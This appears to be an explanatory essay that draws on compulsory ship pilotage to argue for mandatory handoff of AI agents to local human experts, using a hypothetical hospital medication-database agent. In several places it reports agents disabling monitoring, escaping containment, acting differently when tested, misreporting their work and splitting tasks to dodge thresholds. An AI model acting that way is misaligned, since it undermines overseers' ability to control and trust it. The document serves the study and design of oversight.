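# Mandatory handoff of control from AI agents to local experts: lessons from compulsory ship pilotage

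## What compulsory pilotage is, and its counterpart for AI agents

Compulsory pilotage is a legal duty on certain kinds of ships to take a pilot in a defined area, usually a river, a narrow strait or the approach to a port. A pilot is a licensed mariner with expert knowledge of that waterway, who boards the ship for the difficult part of its voyage and leaves afterwards. While aboard, the pilot has the conduct of the ship, which sailors call the conn, and gives the orders that set its course and speed. The master, as maritime law calls the captain, stays in command throughout and answers for the ship to its owner and to the flag state, the country that registers it.

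Pilotage is an old and routine practice. Norway's earliest rules on it date from 1276, according to *Pilotage Law* (2009), a survey of national systems by the marine insurer Gard. In England, a guild of pilots received a royal charter in 1514 and became Trinity House, which oversaw pilotage on the Thames (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *Master of unknown waters*). A pilot boards a ship somewhere in the world every ten seconds, according to the head of the International Maritime Pilots' Association, quoted in Preston's *Mapping safe maritime pilotage* (2026).

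An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions itself. Like a ship's master off an unfamiliar harbour, it may be good at the general work but lack facts about the particular system that a few people there know from memory. A mandatory handoff applies the remedy of compulsory pilotage by requiring the agent to transfer control to a local expert (a human specialist in that place, system or subject) when it reaches a defined danger area.

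### From the boarding ground to the berth

*Piloting Practices*, a chapter of a US National Academies study from the early 1990s, describes how a pilot joins a foreign cargo ship bound for a port on the country's east coast. The pilot boards at sea, before the ship reaches the entrance channel or the bar (the shoal across a harbour mouth), and far enough out to leave inbound and outbound ships a margin of safety. The pilot is therefore on the bridge before the ship reaches the water where a pilot is needed.

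A pilot reaches the ship by launch and climbs up its side. *Riding With the Pilots* (2012), a memoir of a 1977 tanker passage, describes how the third mate and two seamen met the pilot at the top of a rope ladder. The third mate led the way to the bridge while the seamen hauled the ladder in, and the chief mate wrote the pilot's name in the ship's log.

Then the master and pilot brief each other, in what mariners call the master-pilot exchange. The master reports the state of the equipment, how the ship sits in the water and how it handles. The pilot explains the plan for the passage. Preston's group treats the exchange as a continuous process that only begins with the briefing, and notes that language barriers can slow it.

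From here the pilot gives the orders and the crew carry them out. On the Mississippi, according to the Louisiana magazine 64 Parishes, the pilot calls for engine power, "dead slow" and then "slow", while the current helps swing the ship downriver. The pilot also decides when and where to manoeuvre, and agrees with other traffic who goes first and how much room to leave. The master watches and keeps command of the crew. Canada's Royal Commission on Pilotage, quoted in George Quick's *Master / Pilot Relationship*, observed that the master becomes something of an adviser to the pilot by pointing out the ship's peculiarities.

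The expert may change inside the harbour. In most East Coast ports, a bar pilot brings the ship in from the sea, and a docking master, a specialist in berthing, brings it alongside the quay with the help of tugs. On the West Coast, one pilot does the whole job. A ship going up the lower Mississippi to Baton Rouge may need three pilots in turn, because none of them works the whole river. The pilot goes ashore once the ship is moored.

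### Why states compel it

Quick describes pilotage, from the shipowner's point of view, as a service that protects the ship from the hazards of the port. For the port state, the government whose waters the ship is entering, its purpose is to protect the port from hazards the ship brings. If only the owner's interests were at stake, there would be little reason to make pilotage compulsory, because an owner who stood to lose a ship could judge whether a pilot was worth the fee. The case for a legal duty is that it protects the other people in the harbour, who would suffer from a collision or a spill and have no say in how the owner runs the ship.

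A report to the Florida Senate, which Quick also quotes, explains how the conflict arises. A heavier cargo earns the owner more but pushes the hull deeper, leaving less water under the keel and raising the chance of grounding. Caution about tide, wind or visibility lowers that chance but costs the owner money. The report opposed competition between pilots to keep such considerations out of their judgement, because a pilot who cut corners to please an owner would have an edge in winning the next job. The American state laws that Quick describes therefore prevent owners and masters from choosing the pilot or bargaining over terms.

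Quick was for many years an officer of the pilots' section of a maritime union, and this account serves pilots' interests. But some of the evidence for it comes from shipowners. Intertanko, the association of independent tanker owners, told the International Maritime Organization in 1997 that commercial pressure on pilots had caused a number of accidents. In 1978, an Exxon safety manager reported a survey in which 40 percent of respondents said that companies graded captains chiefly on keeping to schedule. These documents are old and don't show how many accidents compulsory pilotage prevents, but the pressure was evidently real and owners knew about it. Pilots' independence also has critics, who say, according to 64 Parishes, that self-governing pilot associations have too much power over who does the work and for how much.

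Most safety rules require or forbid certain actions by a ship, but a pilotage rule, as Marine Link (2024) points out, puts a trained person on the bridge to make sure the ship is handled safely. This makes sense where safe handling depends on current wind and recent silting, which legislators can't specify in advance.

Much of this reasoning carries over to AI agents. An agent's operator, meaning the company or person that deploys it, gains when the work finishes quickly, but a mistake may harm other people. If it may, the port state's argument applies. If the agent can damage only its operator's own files, then only the shipowner's view of pilotage applies, as a service that a prudent operator might choose to buy.

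### A hospital, and four features of a mandatory handoff

In a hypothetical case, a hospital hires an outside company to maintain its computer systems, and the company uses a software agent to do the work. At night, the agent updates servers and fixes faults unsupervised. It also maintains the medication-dispensing database, which controls what the drug cabinets on each ward release, for which patient and in what dose. In this example, the public health authority requires any agent to hand over control to the hospital's own engineer before changing that database.

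One night an update requires changing how the database stores doses. The agent has more expertise in the database software than the engineer, but it has no record that the cabinets on the children's ward are an older model that reads doses in micrograms. Nobody wrote this down when the hospital bought them second-hand. The engineer knows it and takes charge, telling the agent to make a backup, wait until the midnight drug round is over, convert one adult ward and stop. The children's ward will come last, by a different method. The agent runs the commands and reports what happened. When the engineer is satisfied, the agent goes back to its servers.

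Four features make this a mandatory handoff:

1. A rule sets the handoff zone, which is the set of places, actions or conditions where the handoff applies. In the hospital the zone is any change to the dispensing database.
2. Neither the agent nor its operator can waive the rule, however confident the agent is and however late the maintenance company is running.
3. The expert holds a qualification for that particular place. An equally good engineer from another hospital would not know about the cabinets.
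4. The expert directs the work, deciding what happens next and in what order, instead of approving single steps that the agent proposes.

Canadian law is similar, in Gard's summary. In a compulsory area, only a licensed pilot may have the conduct of a ship that is subject to the rule. The pilotage authority can waive this requirement, but those running the ship cannot. Countries disagree about whether a pilot directs the ship or only advises (in Belgium, according to the same survey, the pilot advises). The Royal Commission gave a practical reason for having the pilot direct: in confined water, a ship often has no chance to correct its first choice of course, so there is "not time for advice, consultation and deliberation".

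### Prompts, escalation and off switches

Each of the more familiar controls on AI agents lacks something on that list. A permission prompt stops the agent until the user approves its next command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer, and that being a user is no evidence of knowing the system well. The user can also often switch the prompts off. *The harness is all you need (mostly)*, GitHub's guide to its own coding agent, recommends doing so with a single "Allow All" command, because an agent that halts at every step saves little time. That is a sensible reason, but a shipowner behind schedule would give a similar one for sailing without a pilot.

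Better-qualified approvers would help only partly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a scheme in which an air traffic controller, who is an expert, may accept, override or modify an AI system's recommendation. The recommendation still comes first and frames the controller's decision. Suppose the hospital's engineer had seen only a prompt to approve converting the dose column. The command was well formed and correct for nearly every ward. A tired engineer might well have approved it, because the danger lay in the order of the work and in one ward's cabinets, which the command didn't show.

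With voluntary escalation, the agent decides when to call for help. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses at each step between "play" and "ask", while a human chooses between "trust" and "oversee". Its instructions are to ask when the task is ambiguous, the action could be risky or irreversible, or it is unsure what the user meant. This guidance is reasonable and might make a careful agent stop at a drug database, but an agent that has never heard of the microgram cabinets has no particular reason to feel unsure about them. Under compulsory pilotage, a ship's master must take a pilot whether or not they have doubts.

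A supervisor can also decide when a human should take over. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) starts from a recorded session in which a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found it, and later reported that a set-up step was missing, although the source it had inspected contained it. The supervisor must then choose whether to take over, check the agent's claims more closely, or let it carry on. In the paper's human-directed mode, the person chooses the productive action, much as a pilot directs a ship. But this kind of supervisor responds to signs of trouble, whereas a pilot boards a ship on which nothing has gone wrong.

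Among policy documents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes fairly close to compulsory pilotage. It accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain and calls for human decisions at defined intervention points, which depend on the action's risk and reversibility. But it would let deployers choose which oversight methods to combine, whereas compulsory pilotage takes that kind of choice away from shipowners. It would also relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

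An off switch does less than any of these, since it stops the agent without putting anyone in its place. Just as a ship drifts if it stops its engines in a tidal channel, a database conversion stopped halfway may leave the cabinets reading in two different units.

### How well the parts match

Other writers on AI have drawn on human supervision and related trades. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, review the literature on supervision outside AI and distinguish control, which works in advance or in real time, from oversight. A mandatory handoff is control in their sense. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that many techniques for supervising people will work on agents, some of them better than they work on people. An article in Communications of the ACM examines the metaphor of the "AI co-pilot", which comes from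 aviation and suggests a machine partner under human direction. In pilotage, by contrast, a competent party already has control and must temporarily give it up to someone with local knowledge.

The closest parallel also comes from shipping. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes an automated ship approaching a difficult harbour with support from an operator ashore, who either adjusts the automation or controls single functions directly. This closely resembles remote pilotage, the proposal to pilot ships from land. But the shore operator takes direct control only "if necessary", so there is no fixed line at which the operator must take over, as there is for a pilot.

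| On the water | Counterpart for an AI agent | In the hospital | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | The agent | The maintenance agent | Weak. Both have the means to act, but a master is a person with a licence to lose |
| Crew | The agent again | The same agent | Weak. Nobody separate carries out the expert's orders |
| Shipowner | The operator | The maintenance company | Good. Both gain from speed and choose what to send |
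| Pilot | The local expert | The hospital's engineer | Fair. The local knowledge matches; the independence depends on who employs the expert |
| Port state | A public body with power over the operator | The health authority | Weak wherever no such body exists, since a company can waive its own policy |
| Pilotage area | The handoff zone | Changes to the dispensing database | Fair. A chart shows where water begins; the reach of a software change is harder to see |

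The engineer may not be fully independent. As in pilotage, the operator, here the maintenance company, does not pay the expert. But the hospital does, and it wants its cabinets working by morning. This arrangement has a precedent, since some ports employ pilots directly (London did in Gard's survey). If the hospital ran the agent itself, though, the engineer would work for the operator and lose the buffer against commercial pressure that Quick values.

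The comparison is weakest on time. A ship keeps moving while people talk, and the National Academies single out narrow waterways with nowhere to anchor or tie up as places where an emergency leaves no way out. An agent can usually pause, save its work and wait for the engineer to arrive. This removes much of the Royal Commission's argument for direction, because there is time for advice. Two arguments for direction remain. Local knowledge changes the plan as well as the single step, as in the example of the microgram cabinets, and a long task has a great many steps. For a short task with one dangerous command, a qualified person's approval might work just as well as direction.

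Copying makes handoff easier in one way and harder in another. The engineer can have the agent rehearse the conversion on a duplicate of the database, which no pilot can do with a real ship in a real channel. But a maintenance company may also run copies of one agent in forty hospitals, which may all reach the same update on the same night, each needing a different engineer. A ship can run aground in only one place, whereas Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that agents move fast and can act across many systems at once, so that a small mistake spreads.

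An agent may also be master and crew at once. Quick distinguishes authority, the right to act, from power, the ability to act. In pilotage waters the pilot has the authority to direct the ship and the master has the power to command the crew, so the ship moves only when the two agree. The hospital's engineer has the authority, but the agent both types the commands and reports their results. On a ship's bridge, the pilot can see through the window whether the bow is swinging, and the master, who isn't steering, is free to watch for the pilot's mistakes. The engineer has neither safeguard unless the hospital provides a separate view of the database and a second person to watch.

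## How the boundary of the expert's zone is drawn and enforced

Pilotage law defines its zone in two parts, an area of water fixed by coordinates and a description of the ships that need a pilot there. The same channel can be inside the zone for a loaded tanker and outside it for a fishing boat. A handoff zone for AI agents needs both parts. In the hospital example, the health authority must specify which systems the zone covers and which changes to them require a handoff.

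### Canada's compulsory areas

Canada divides its waters among four pilotage authorities. The Atlantic Pilotage Authority, which covers the east, lists 20 areas in *Compulsory Areas*where ships must take a pilot. If conditions in a port change enough to affect safety, the authority may hire an outside facilitator to run a formal risk assessment, which helps it decide whether to require pilots there.

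In these areas, the Government of Canada's *General Pilotage Regulations* (2000) require a pilot on most Canadian ships of more than 1,500 gross tonnage, a measure of enclosed volume. Foreign ships need one at almost any size. The regulations presumably use the flag as a proxy for local knowledge because the flag is easier to check. Other exceptions depend on what the ship is doing. A ferry running between its usual terminals with its usual officers is exempt, but needs a pilot to enter a port that isn't on its schedule. In one part of the Strait of Canso, a ship up to 225.5 metres long needs a pilot only to move alongside another ship or away from one.

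On the Pacific coast, the Government of Canada sets the limit at 350 gross tonnage for most ships. A Canadian cargo ship of 1,000 gross tonnage therefore needs a pilot to enter Vancouver, unless its officers know the waters well enough to earn a waiver, but it doesn't need one to enter Halifax. Ships don't suddenly become dangerous at either coast's limit.

Some ports require pilots on smaller ships when the possible harm is greater. In the late 1990s, according to Gard, Hong Kong required a pilot on any ship of 3,000 tons or more. The threshold was 1,000 tons for ships carrying dangerous goods and 300 tons for ships that were hard to manoeuvre, and gas carriers needed a pilot at any size.

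### The Great Barrier Reef and the Torres Strait

The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) regulates coastal pilotage in parts of the Great Barrier Reef and the Torres Strait, the passage between Australia and New Guinea. Pilotage has been compulsory on the Reef since 1991 and in the strait since 2006 to protect sensitive waters from collisions, groundings and oil spills, according to AMSA's *Coastal pilotage exemptions*.

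The *Navigation Act 2012* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2012) sets a simpler ship threshold than Canada's. It covers ships at least 70 metres long, and loaded oil tankers, chemical carriers and liquefied gas carriers of any length, so a 60-metre tanker needs a pilot only when it is loaded.

The western edge of the Torres Strait zone depends on the ship's draught, the depth of its hull below the waterline. In AMSA's *Coastal pilotage* (2022), a notice to shipping, the zone starts about 15 nautical miles sooner for eastbound ships that draw 8 metres or more. AMSA's *Marine Order 54 (Coastal Pilotage) 2026* (2026), a draft for consultation, sets that threshold at 9 metres. It also defines draught as the depth when the ship is stopped, which matters because a ship sits lower when it moves through shallow water.

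The final order took effect on 1 September 2026. Some respondents to the consultation had asked for an independent, risk-based review and a new framework for exemptions. The regulator, AMSA, replied in its *Marine Order 54 (Coastal pilotage) Reissue Consultation Report* (2026) that both were outside the scope of its review and that the current exemption model was working effectively.

A state can draw a zone larger than the area in which it can punish people for breaking the zone's rules. Hydrographers Passage, one of Australia's five compulsory pilotage areas, lies beyond the territorial sea, the coastal belt over which a state has sovereignty. Under the Navigation Act, the master of a foreign ship commits an offence by going without a pilot only if the ship is in an Australian port, entering or leaving one, or in Australia's internal waters or territorial sea. The master of a foreign ship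 that used the passage without calling at an Australian port would therefore not commit that offence. A health authority may likewise be unable to punish a maintenance company based abroad.

### Taking control before the danger starts

The zone has to start far enough out for the pilot to board before the ship reaches the hazard. For tankers and gas carriers bound for the Canaport terminal in New Brunswick, the Government of Canada extends the compulsory area seaward and puts the boarding place along its outer edge. On the way out, the pilot leaves the ship nearly two nautical miles inside that edge. Similarly, at the eastern end of the Torres Strait, an arriving ship enters the zone about two nautical miles before the point where a departing ship leaves it.

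The larger margin on arrival suits ships because a pilot needs time to board and take stock, while a departing ship is leaving the hazard behind. An expert taking over from a software agent also needs time to take stock, but the hazard can remain after the change is made. The hospital's engineer should take over before the agent removes the old version of the database software, while it is still easy to go back. An error in the new version may not show until a nurse opens a drug cabinet hours later, so the engineer should keep control at least until the next drug round has gone normally.

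### Four ways to draw a zone for an agent

Companies that build advanced AI already face the question of which decisions to reserve for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "handoff" for the opposite transfer, from people to AI. It describes companies giving agents AI research to do, then the checking of that research, and eventually the decisions. At Anthropic, agents led 26 percent of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People at these companies still make the major go-ahead decisions, such as whether to release a model.

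These figures come from voluntary disclosures, and each company chooses its own measures. But the report contains a current example of each of the four main ways to draw a zone. These examples are proposals or practices that a company can drop, so none is yet binding like a pilotage rule.

A zone drawn **by system or place** is the most like a pilotage area marked on a chart. Pistillo and colleagues propose tracking agents' access to training runs and to the suites of tests that evaluate new models, and a rule could close those systems to agents working alone. Such a zone is easy to describe and to lock, but an agent may still be able to affect a closed system by changing other software it depends on. If the hospital's dispensing database relies on a shared program to convert units, the agent could change a child's dose by updating that program, without touching the database.

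A zone drawn **by type of action** applies wherever the action happens. Companies might, for example, let only people deploy a model or shut down a training run. AI companies also use automated classifiers to block risky actions by agents, but users can change the blocked categories and add exceptions, so these blocks don't meet the requirement that operators be unable to waive the rule. In the hospital, the reserved action might be any change to how a system stores doses. This would cover an edit to the unit-conversion program if whoever wrote the rule had thought to list such changes.

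A zone defined by **subject matter** covers more. One possible subject is the oversight of the agents themselves. Pistillo and colleagues list weakening oversight among the decisions a company might reserve for humans, and they point out that a taxonomy of AI research tasks by the research group Epoch AI leaves out decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. At the hospital, a zone for children's medicines would include the database, the unit-conversion program and even a printed dosing chart. But somebody has to decide what a task is about, and the agent often sees the task first.

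The last method is to draw the boundary **by the size of the possible harm**. Pistillo and colleagues use "authorization" for approving decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. Nobody can measure possible harm in advance the way they can measure a ship, so a rule needs a substitute. One is a limit on how much computing power an agent may use on experiments before it needs approval. Tonnage is a similar substitute, and both can mislead. An agent needs very little computing power to switch off a monitor, or to make a one-line edit that could cause a drug cabinet to read micrograms as milligrams.

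Pilotage rules usually combine several of these tests, and the hospital's rule should too. It could cover every change to the dispensing database and the programs that feed it, along with any change of dose units elsewhere.

### Fixed lines and the agent's own judgement

With a fixed boundary, an owner can tell before sailing whether a ship will need a pilot, and an inspector can check afterwards whether it carried one. Australian law requires the pilot to give the master a certificate before leaving the ship, which serves as a record of the pilotage. An auditor could similarly check a hospital's logs to see whether an engineer's session accompanied every change to the database.

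Fixed limits also misclassify some cases. A 71-metre ship with an excellent crew needs a pilot on the Reef even on a calm, clear day, while a 69-metre cargo ship with drums of pesticide on deck does not. A fixed rule also does not cover new hazards until somebody rewrites it.

Alternatively, the agent can detect the boundary itself, as in voluntary escalation. It might notice an unfamiliar cabinet model that nobody had thought to put in a rule, but it can also miss a danger it has no record of. Testing may not reveal how often this happens because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, AI models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

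A separate monitor does not rely on the agent's own judgement, but it may act too late. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

Canada combines fixed limits with judgement. The Government of Canada lets the Atlantic authority require a pilot on a normally exempt fishing vessel, ferry or small tug if the ship's condition, its operations or the weather makes it a risk. On the Pacific coast, similar dangers cancel the waivers that experienced crews can earn. In both cases, judgement is used to require pilots on more ships, and the master cannot use it to exempt a ship.

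The same principle would work for agents. An agent could add a task to the zone if it had doubts, but could never remove one, however confident it was. The fixed rule would still apply if the agent failed to notice a danger. Too many false alarms would waste the engineer's time, and whether they are worth it depends on how much harm a missed hazard would do.

Regulators sometimes have good reason to replace a fixed trigger with judgement. AMSA had proposed that a pilot take a proficiency check in a simulator after any incident. The final order requires a check after an incident only if AMSA reasonably considers that the incident raises a concern about the pilot's performance. Checks are still automatic after a suspension or more than six months away from the work. The change spares pilots a pointless test after, for example, an engine failure they didn't cause. Because the regulator makes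 the judgement, this approach is also safer than letting an agent judge its own case.

### Splitting a task to stay under the limit

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. On both Canadian coasts, the rules add together the tonnage of vessels that travel as a unit, so an owner can't avoid pilotage by dividing a cargo among barges behind one tug. The Atlantic rules are stricter for a tug towing more than one vessel, presumably because a string of barges is harder to control than a single hull of the same size. Such a tug needs a pilot above 500 combined gross tonnage instead of 1,500.

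Software work is much easier to divide than cargo. Suppose the health authority required the engineer only for changes to more than 1,000 dose records. An agent could convert 9,000 records in ten batches of 900, each below the limit. It might do this without intending to evade the rule, since agents routinely break long jobs into short steps. A maintenance company running late might deliberately keep each batch under the limit, or give one batch to each of ten copies of the agent.

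The remedy is to count the way Canada does. The limit should apply to the total number of records changed over, say, a month by all copies of the agent and any helpers they start. Pistillo and colleagues similarly propose measuring what agents can do "alone or in groups able to coordinate". The hospital has to count the changes from its own log, because an agent working on one batch may not have information about the other nine.

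Having no minimum would be simpler for the dispensing database. One wrong record can poison a child, so the database is more like a gas carrier, which needed a pilot in Hong Kong whatever its size.

### Locks outside the agent

Usually nothing physically stops a ship from entering a compulsory area without a pilot, so the law relies on deterrence. The Navigation Act set a maximum of 600 penalty units for the criminal offence and 6,000 for the civil penalty (a penalty unit is a sum of money fixed by law). Such penalties can deter masters and owners, but not an AI agent. Its operator would pay any fine, probably after the harm was done.

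Software allows stronger enforcement, because a system can reject the agent's command. In the hospital, the agent's account could read the dispensing database but not change it. Only the hospital's own sign-in system could grant permission to make changes, and neither the agent nor the maintenance company could alter that system. To start the conversion, the engineer would sign in and open a session for that job, and the agent would work through the session until the engineer closed it. Outside a session, the agent's command to change the database would fail even if the agent hadn't noticed that it had reached the zone, whereas a written instruction to stop at the database works only if the agent follows it.

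The agent must also be unable to alter or bypass the lock. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that agents with strong hacking skills have got around restrictions meant to contain them. A maintenance agent might not need such skills, because its ordinary job may give it administrator rights over the machine that runs the database. With those rights it could overwrite the database's files or restore an old backup, regardless of its database account's permissions. The hospital would have to take back control of that machine, the backups and the sign-in system. The drawback is that the agent could then do less routine work unaided.

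The hospital should also test the lock. Pistillo and colleagues describe how US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds to see how many they catch. Similarly, the hospital could give the agent a harmless-looking task that crosses the boundary on a duplicate system, then check that the command fails and appears in the log.

A lock also needs an emergency override. The Government of Canada allows the Atlantic authority to waive pilotage for ships that are in distress, doing rescue work or seeking refuge. The authority can also grant a waiver when no pilot is available, but the applicant must state the cargo, the draught and whether the master knows the route. Similarly, the hospital might give a senior pharmacist on duty an emergency credential and record every use.

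On the Reef, a shipowner who wants an exemption must apply to both AMSA and the marine park authority, and neither can grant it alone. The hospital could likewise require a second signature for any non-urgent exception. In Canada, the Atlantic authority may waive pilotage if pilots refuse to work, unless they refuse because of the safety of the ship. Under a similar rule, if the hospital's engineer declined to start the conversion because it looked unsafe, the maintenance company could not report that no engineer was available and ask for the key.

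## When handing over reduces the expected loss

Calling in an expert costs money and takes time. It also adds risk, because the expert has to catch up with work already under way. Handing over makes sense only if the expert is safer than the agent by enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

### The basic rule

Let L be the loss if an accident happens, and pA the probability of an accident if the agent carries on alone. The expected loss is then pA × L. If the expert takes over, the probability becomes pH + t, where pH is the expert's own accident probability and t is the amount that the transfer adds, for instance because the expert misjudges how far the agent has got. The expert also costs c in fees and delay. The expected cost of handing over is therefore (pH + t) × L + c, which is lower than pA × L when:

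L(pA − pH − t) > c

With invented figures for the hospital, a botched dose conversion would cost $10 million in repairs and harm to patients. The agent has a 0.4 percent chance of causing one, and the engineer a 0.1 percent chance. The transfer itself adds 0.05 percentage points, and the hospital charges the maintenance company $2,000 for the engineer's time. Handing over cuts the probability of an accident by 0.25 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by $25,000. This is far more than the $2,000 charge, so the agent should hand over.

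Suppose a better agent lowers pA to 0.16 percent. Handing over would reduce the expected loss by only $1,000, which is less than it costs, so the agent should keep control even though the engineer is still less likely to cause an accident. Handing over breaks even when pA is 0.17 percent.

The transfer risk matters more as agents improve. It reduces the benefit of a handoff from $30,000 to $25,000 with the weaker agent, and from $6,000 to $1,000 with the better one. If a better briefing cut t to 0.03 percent, the gain with the better agent would rise to $3,000 and the handoff would be worthwhile again.

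The rule leaves out the possibility that an expert who spots trouble early will reduce the size of the loss, L, as well as its probability. The rule also counts a 0.4 percent chance of losing $10 million as exactly $40,000, but a health authority might reasonably pay more than that to avoid the risk of poisoning a ward of patients.

### Why an operator would refuse

The maintenance company may not bear the whole loss. Suppose it would pay only 5 percent. In the case where handing over is worth $25,000, the company's share of the benefit is $1,250. The engineer costs $2,000, so the company declines to hand over. On average, this saves the company $750 and leaves everyone together $23,000 worse off.

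Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and this one is the economic case for compulsion. The port state's argument for pilotage is the same, and this example puts figures on it. If the company bears 5 percent of the loss, it would call the engineer voluntarily only if the agent's accident probability was above 0.55 percent. If that probability was 0.4 percent, the company would have to bear more than 8 percent of the loss before it would make the call.

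The law could instead make the company liable for all the harm. A company that judged the odds correctly would then call the engineer without being required to. But this fails if the company doesn't have $10 million or misjudges pA. The maintenance agent has no record of the microgram cabinets, so it might put its own accident probability at 0.1 percent. The handoff would then look worthless, whatever share of the loss the company bears.

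Compulsory handoff also has a cost, because a fixed zone includes tasks that the agent could safely have done alone. Suppose the zone contains a mixture of the two cases above. Each unnecessary handoff wastes $1,000, and each necessary one saves $23,000. The rule then saves money overall if more than one task in 24 is dangerous. That is a small share, but a health authority that extended the zone to every routine update would probably fall below it.

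### Learning when to defer

Applying the rule to each case requires estimates of pA and pH for that case. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, derives these estimates from records of past decisions. A model trained this way answers some cases itself and passes the rest to a person.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, developed learning to defer from an older method, rejection learning, which gives a model a fixed penalty for each case it passes on. Under rejection learning, the decision to pass depends only on the model's confidence. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, so that pH is higher than pA in the basic rule, the patients are better off with the model's answer.

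Their remedy is to score the final answer during training, whether the model or the person gave it, so the model learns to pass on cases where the person is likely to do better. They tested this with three simulated decision-makers, one accurate, one heavily biased and one inconsistent. Deferring made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors count equally, the ideal policy is for the model to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. A charge for the expert's time can be added. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the penalty for deferring is a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed fee. If each error counts as 1 and the fee is c divided by L, this gives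 the basic rule without the transfer risk. In the hospital example, the fee would be 0.0002.

Optimising such a policy directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier and train it on a substitute measure of error. They prove that a classifier with the lowest possible substitute error makes the same choices as the ideal policy.

Training the model and the deferral decision together also lets the model specialise. In one of their examples, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, while the model can draw only straight boundaries. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and will probably not separate the classes in either. With joint training, the model can leave the larger group to the expert and be fitted mainly to the smaller one.

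Learning to defer is attractive when the expert has local knowledge, because the model can be trained without data on why the expert does better. An agent could learn from past jobs that engineers make fewer mistakes with dispensing databases, even if no record mentions the cabinets. But it would need a great many jobs. An engineer who goes wrong 0.1 percent of the time would make about ten errors in 10,000 conversions, and no hospital has records of that many. The method suits X-rays and content moderation, where the same kind of decision comes up thousands of times a week.

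### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Learning to defer also treats each case as separate, but an agent changes the system it is working on, and some of those changes cannot be undone.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for agents that learn by trying actions and collecting rewards. In Kosoy's example of a trap, one action earns a reward of 1 at every step, while the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. No learning method can do well in both, because an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by risking the trap. Most methods with proven performance guarantees assume that no such traps exist or that somebody resets the system after each attempt.

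Kosoy's solution is to let the agent delegate. At each step it can either act or have an advisor act in its place while it watches. The method works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it.
2. It draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan for it for a fixed period.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would never take that action according to any hypothesis still on the list. If so, it delegates.
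4. It updates the probabilities after every step and strikes off hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

The check works because Kosoy assumes an advisor who never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The advisor must also have at least a small chance of choosing the best action in every state, but can otherwise be mediocre. The agent can learn to outperform the advisor.

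Kosoy proves upper limits on the number of delegations and on regret, which is the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the limit on delegations doubles and the limit on total regret rises eightfold, so the limit on regret per step halves. The proof assumes that the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite and that one of the hypotheses is true.

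Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the limit on states. Their agent assigns probabilities to a collection of models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches, say, 95 percent, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It defers to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, if that plan has a worst-case value of zero or if following the mentor looks better than the plan by more than a random margin.

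In the long run, this agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers falls towards zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, provided that a program of limited complexity could detect the event. This holds even if the agent's designers couldn't have described the event in advance.

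The hospital example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Nothing the agent has seen rules out a world that is normal until somebody changes the dose column, after which every reward is zero forever. A sufficiently pessimistic agent includes that world in its planning, so it leaves the column alone or defers to the engineer.

But the protection covers only unprecedented events. Once the engineer has converted one adult ward, the agent has a precedent for changing a dose column, and it has no information showing that the precedent doesn't apply to a ward with microgram cabinets. The health authority's rule would require the engineer for both wards.

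*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a newer design with a simpler trigger. The agent is built to believe that very large negative rewards are possible, although its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. An agent used to high rewards therefore expects that trying something new could lose it far more than it could gain. When the value it predicts for its own best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the agent's confidence recovers.

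The agent also hands over at random so that it can learn from its mentors. The chance that it starts one of these random handovers is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to match or beat its best mentor at almost all steps, and they give a rate for this, which Cohen and Hutter did not. They also show that the agent won't cause a simple unprecedented event before a mentor does.

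Nobody can run either agent as the papers define it. Cohen and Hutter describe theirs as tractable only with very simple sets of models. Ebtekar and Cohen build on AIXI, an idealised learner that no computer can implement exactly. For practical systems, the papers offer a reason for an agent to treat novelty as a danger, and a proof that an agent that does so can still be useful.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

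Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure an agent's success by multiplying together its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. In most learning theory, an agent does well if its average error shrinks over time, which allows for any number of disasters along the way. The difference matters in the hospital example, where a 0.4 percent risk of an accident per conversion amounts to a 63 percent chance of at least one accident over 250 conversions.

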